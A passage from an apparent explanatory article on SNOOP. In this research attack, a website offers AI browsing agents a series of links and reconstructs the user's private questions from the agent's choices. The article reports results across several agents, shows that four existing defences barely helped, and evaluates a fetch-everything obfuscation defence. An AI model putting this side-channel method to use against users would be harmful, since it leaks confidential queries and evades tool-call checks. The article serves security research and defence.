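| Count | How many requests it makes | 90.2% | 73.5% | 0.75 |
| Order | The order in which it opens pages | 94.1% | 67.9% | 0.59 |
| Size | How much of a file it asks for | 41.5% | 62.4% | 0.45 |
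| Timing | How long it waits | 87.3% | 58.6% | 0.37 |

A perfect reading would give 2 bits. The agent's choice of link comes closest, and each probe takes 6.4 seconds, compared with 26.5 for timing. Delays on the network and in the agent's own work add noise to the timing signal, but when an agent opens a link about repairs, there is little doubt about which link it chose.

Offering more links at once does not help the attacker. When Liang and colleagues offered 16 clearly different subjects instead of four, accuracy fell to 50%, and by the same formula each choice reveals about 1.05 bits, less than with four. SNOOP therefore starts with broad subjects and offers narrower ones after each choice. It keeps its place if the agent leaves and returns, and goes back a step when the agent stops responding. At the end, a language model writes the question that best fits the agent's choices.

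### Reconstructing questions and profiles

The researchers tested four agents (Codex, OpenHands, IterResearch and Open Deep Research), each with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They used 500 questions from Stack Exchange and 378 conversation turns written for 26 personas with known characteristics. SNOOP recovered the concepts in the Stack Exchange questions with an average F1 of 0.89 and facts about the personas with an F1 of 0.80. It needed about six probes per question.

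The recovered concepts come from the agents' choices, not from the language model guessing well. When the researchers replaced Codex's choices with random ones, F1 fell from about 0.8 to 0.1. The user would have little reason to suspect an attack. In the same setting, the agent's answers still covered 87% of the concepts in the reference answers, compared with 93% without the attack, and were typically 1.3 times as long.

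The headline scores are somewhat generous. A concept close to the right one earns half a point, so a high score means the attacker knows the subject, not the user's words. The 0.89 also excludes the 6% of runs that produced no readable path, and counting those as zero would lower it to about 0.84. Scores varied by subject, from 0.93 for finance to 0.63 for technology, and the profile scores for individual personas ranged from zero to above 0.9.

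The experiment also made it easy for the attacker to get a link in front of the agent. Liang and colleagues saved a copy of the web pages that the tasks required, used trial runs to find which ones the agents opened early, and put the link on about 2,600 of them. A real attacker would need to control a page that the target agent happens to visit. They would also have to work out which visits belong to the same question or user, whereas SNOOP's reconstruction step starts with paths already grouped by question. Grouping the visits would be hard if a provider's servers fetched pages for thousands of customers.

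The choice signal is a side channel in the stricter usage, although Liang and colleagues call it covert. Some other signals are harder to classify. The presence signal, for example, works only if the agent's response to an optional link matches a code the site has assigned to each subject, which is closer to sending a message for the site. Training a model to refuse suspicious instructions could weaken a coded signal, but it can't stop the model from choosing a relevant link.

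### Four defences that barely helped

The researchers tried four existing defences against SNOOP. One marks outside text as untrusted, another filters what goes into and out of the agent's tools, a third checks that each tool call serves the user's task, and the fourth, Fides, tracks where data came from and who may read it. None reduced F1 by more than 0.03. Agents produced readable paths slightly less often, with the largest drop from 94% to 87% of runs.

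These defences check requests for problems, and these requests had none. A page about repairs serves the user's task, and its address contains no private text. In the same environment, the agents usually resisted an attack that tried to extract a secret directly, which succeeded in only 0.38% of trials.

A stricter version of Fides could have stopped the leak by blocking every request influenced by confidential data. It would also have blocked all web research, because the researchers labelled the user's question as confidential and every page the agent opens depends on that question. The agents kept browsing, so the tested version must have allowed such requests.

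OpenAI's public-address rule was not among the four. It would block pages that a site creates while the agent browses, but it would not stop the agent from leaking information through its choice of previously published pages.

### Fetching more than the agent needs

Liang and colleagues propose a defence called Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval. When the agent opens a page, the software around it fetches everything the page links to, regardless of what the user asked. The agent then reads and chooses among these local copies, so the site doesn't see which ones it chose. If the agent needs anything else, the software requests it together with unrelated pages in random order.

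The first step comes close to non-interference, because the site receives the same requests whatever is in Ms Adeyemi's file. But later requests depend on what the agent needs, and the unrelated pages only disguise them.

F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for the Stack Exchange questions and from 0.80 to 0.39 for the personas. Almost all of the drop came from precision. For the questions, precision fell from 0.87 to 0.29 while recall hardly changed. The attacker still had nearly every correct concept, but about seven in ten concepts on its list were now wrong, and it could not tell which.

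That protects a user whose secret is one interest among many, but it does less for a firm that wants to conceal one striking fact, because the fact is still on the list. An observer who followed the same agent for weeks might also notice that some subjects recur while the decoys change. The researchers tested the defence against the original attack, not one designed to get round it.

The defence's main drawback is extra web traffic. Page fetches more than quadrupled, from 6.5 to 27.9 per question and from 5.9 to 26.4 per turn of conversation. The model processed 1.1 to 1.3 times as much text and took about 1.3 times as long. Liang and colleagues do not report whether the agents' answers got worse. The defence also conflicts with the fetch caps that limit deliberate leaks, because a cap of ten would not allow the extra pages. A firm could avoid this conflict by counting only the requests that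 depend on the agent's choices toward the cap.

### Before and after March 2026

In a March 2026 survey, Kim and colleagues wrote that they knew of no work on side channels in agents. They had searched for literature from 2023 to October 2025 and excluded work on standalone models. That exclusion covers the attacks that exploit token lengths and shared caches, which target any service that runs a language model, with or without tools. Whisper Leak, which concerns the same kind of service, appeared in November 2025, just after the search period.

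The remark was not quite accurate, because at least two exceptions, AgentPrint and the attack on domain sequences, had appeared by October 2025. Both deal specifically with agents. Still, the remark fairly described how little work there was. SkillWatermark followed in August 2026, and PolicySniff and SNOOP in November.

All of these are laboratory results. The researchers recorded their own traffic, attacked their own deployments or browsed a saved copy of the web, and none reports such an attack against a real target. The nearest examples outside the laboratory are demonstrations on live products, such as Radware's ZombieAgent and Ayush Paul's attack on Claude, both of which relied on instructions planted in material the agent read.

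The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence of absence for some of these attacks than for others. An internet provider can analyse packet sizes without leaving a trace, so its victims would have nothing to report. But an attacker on a shared GPU would slow the model to a third of its speed, and a website like SNOOP's would leave an odd series of visits in the agent's transcript, where an operator could find it.
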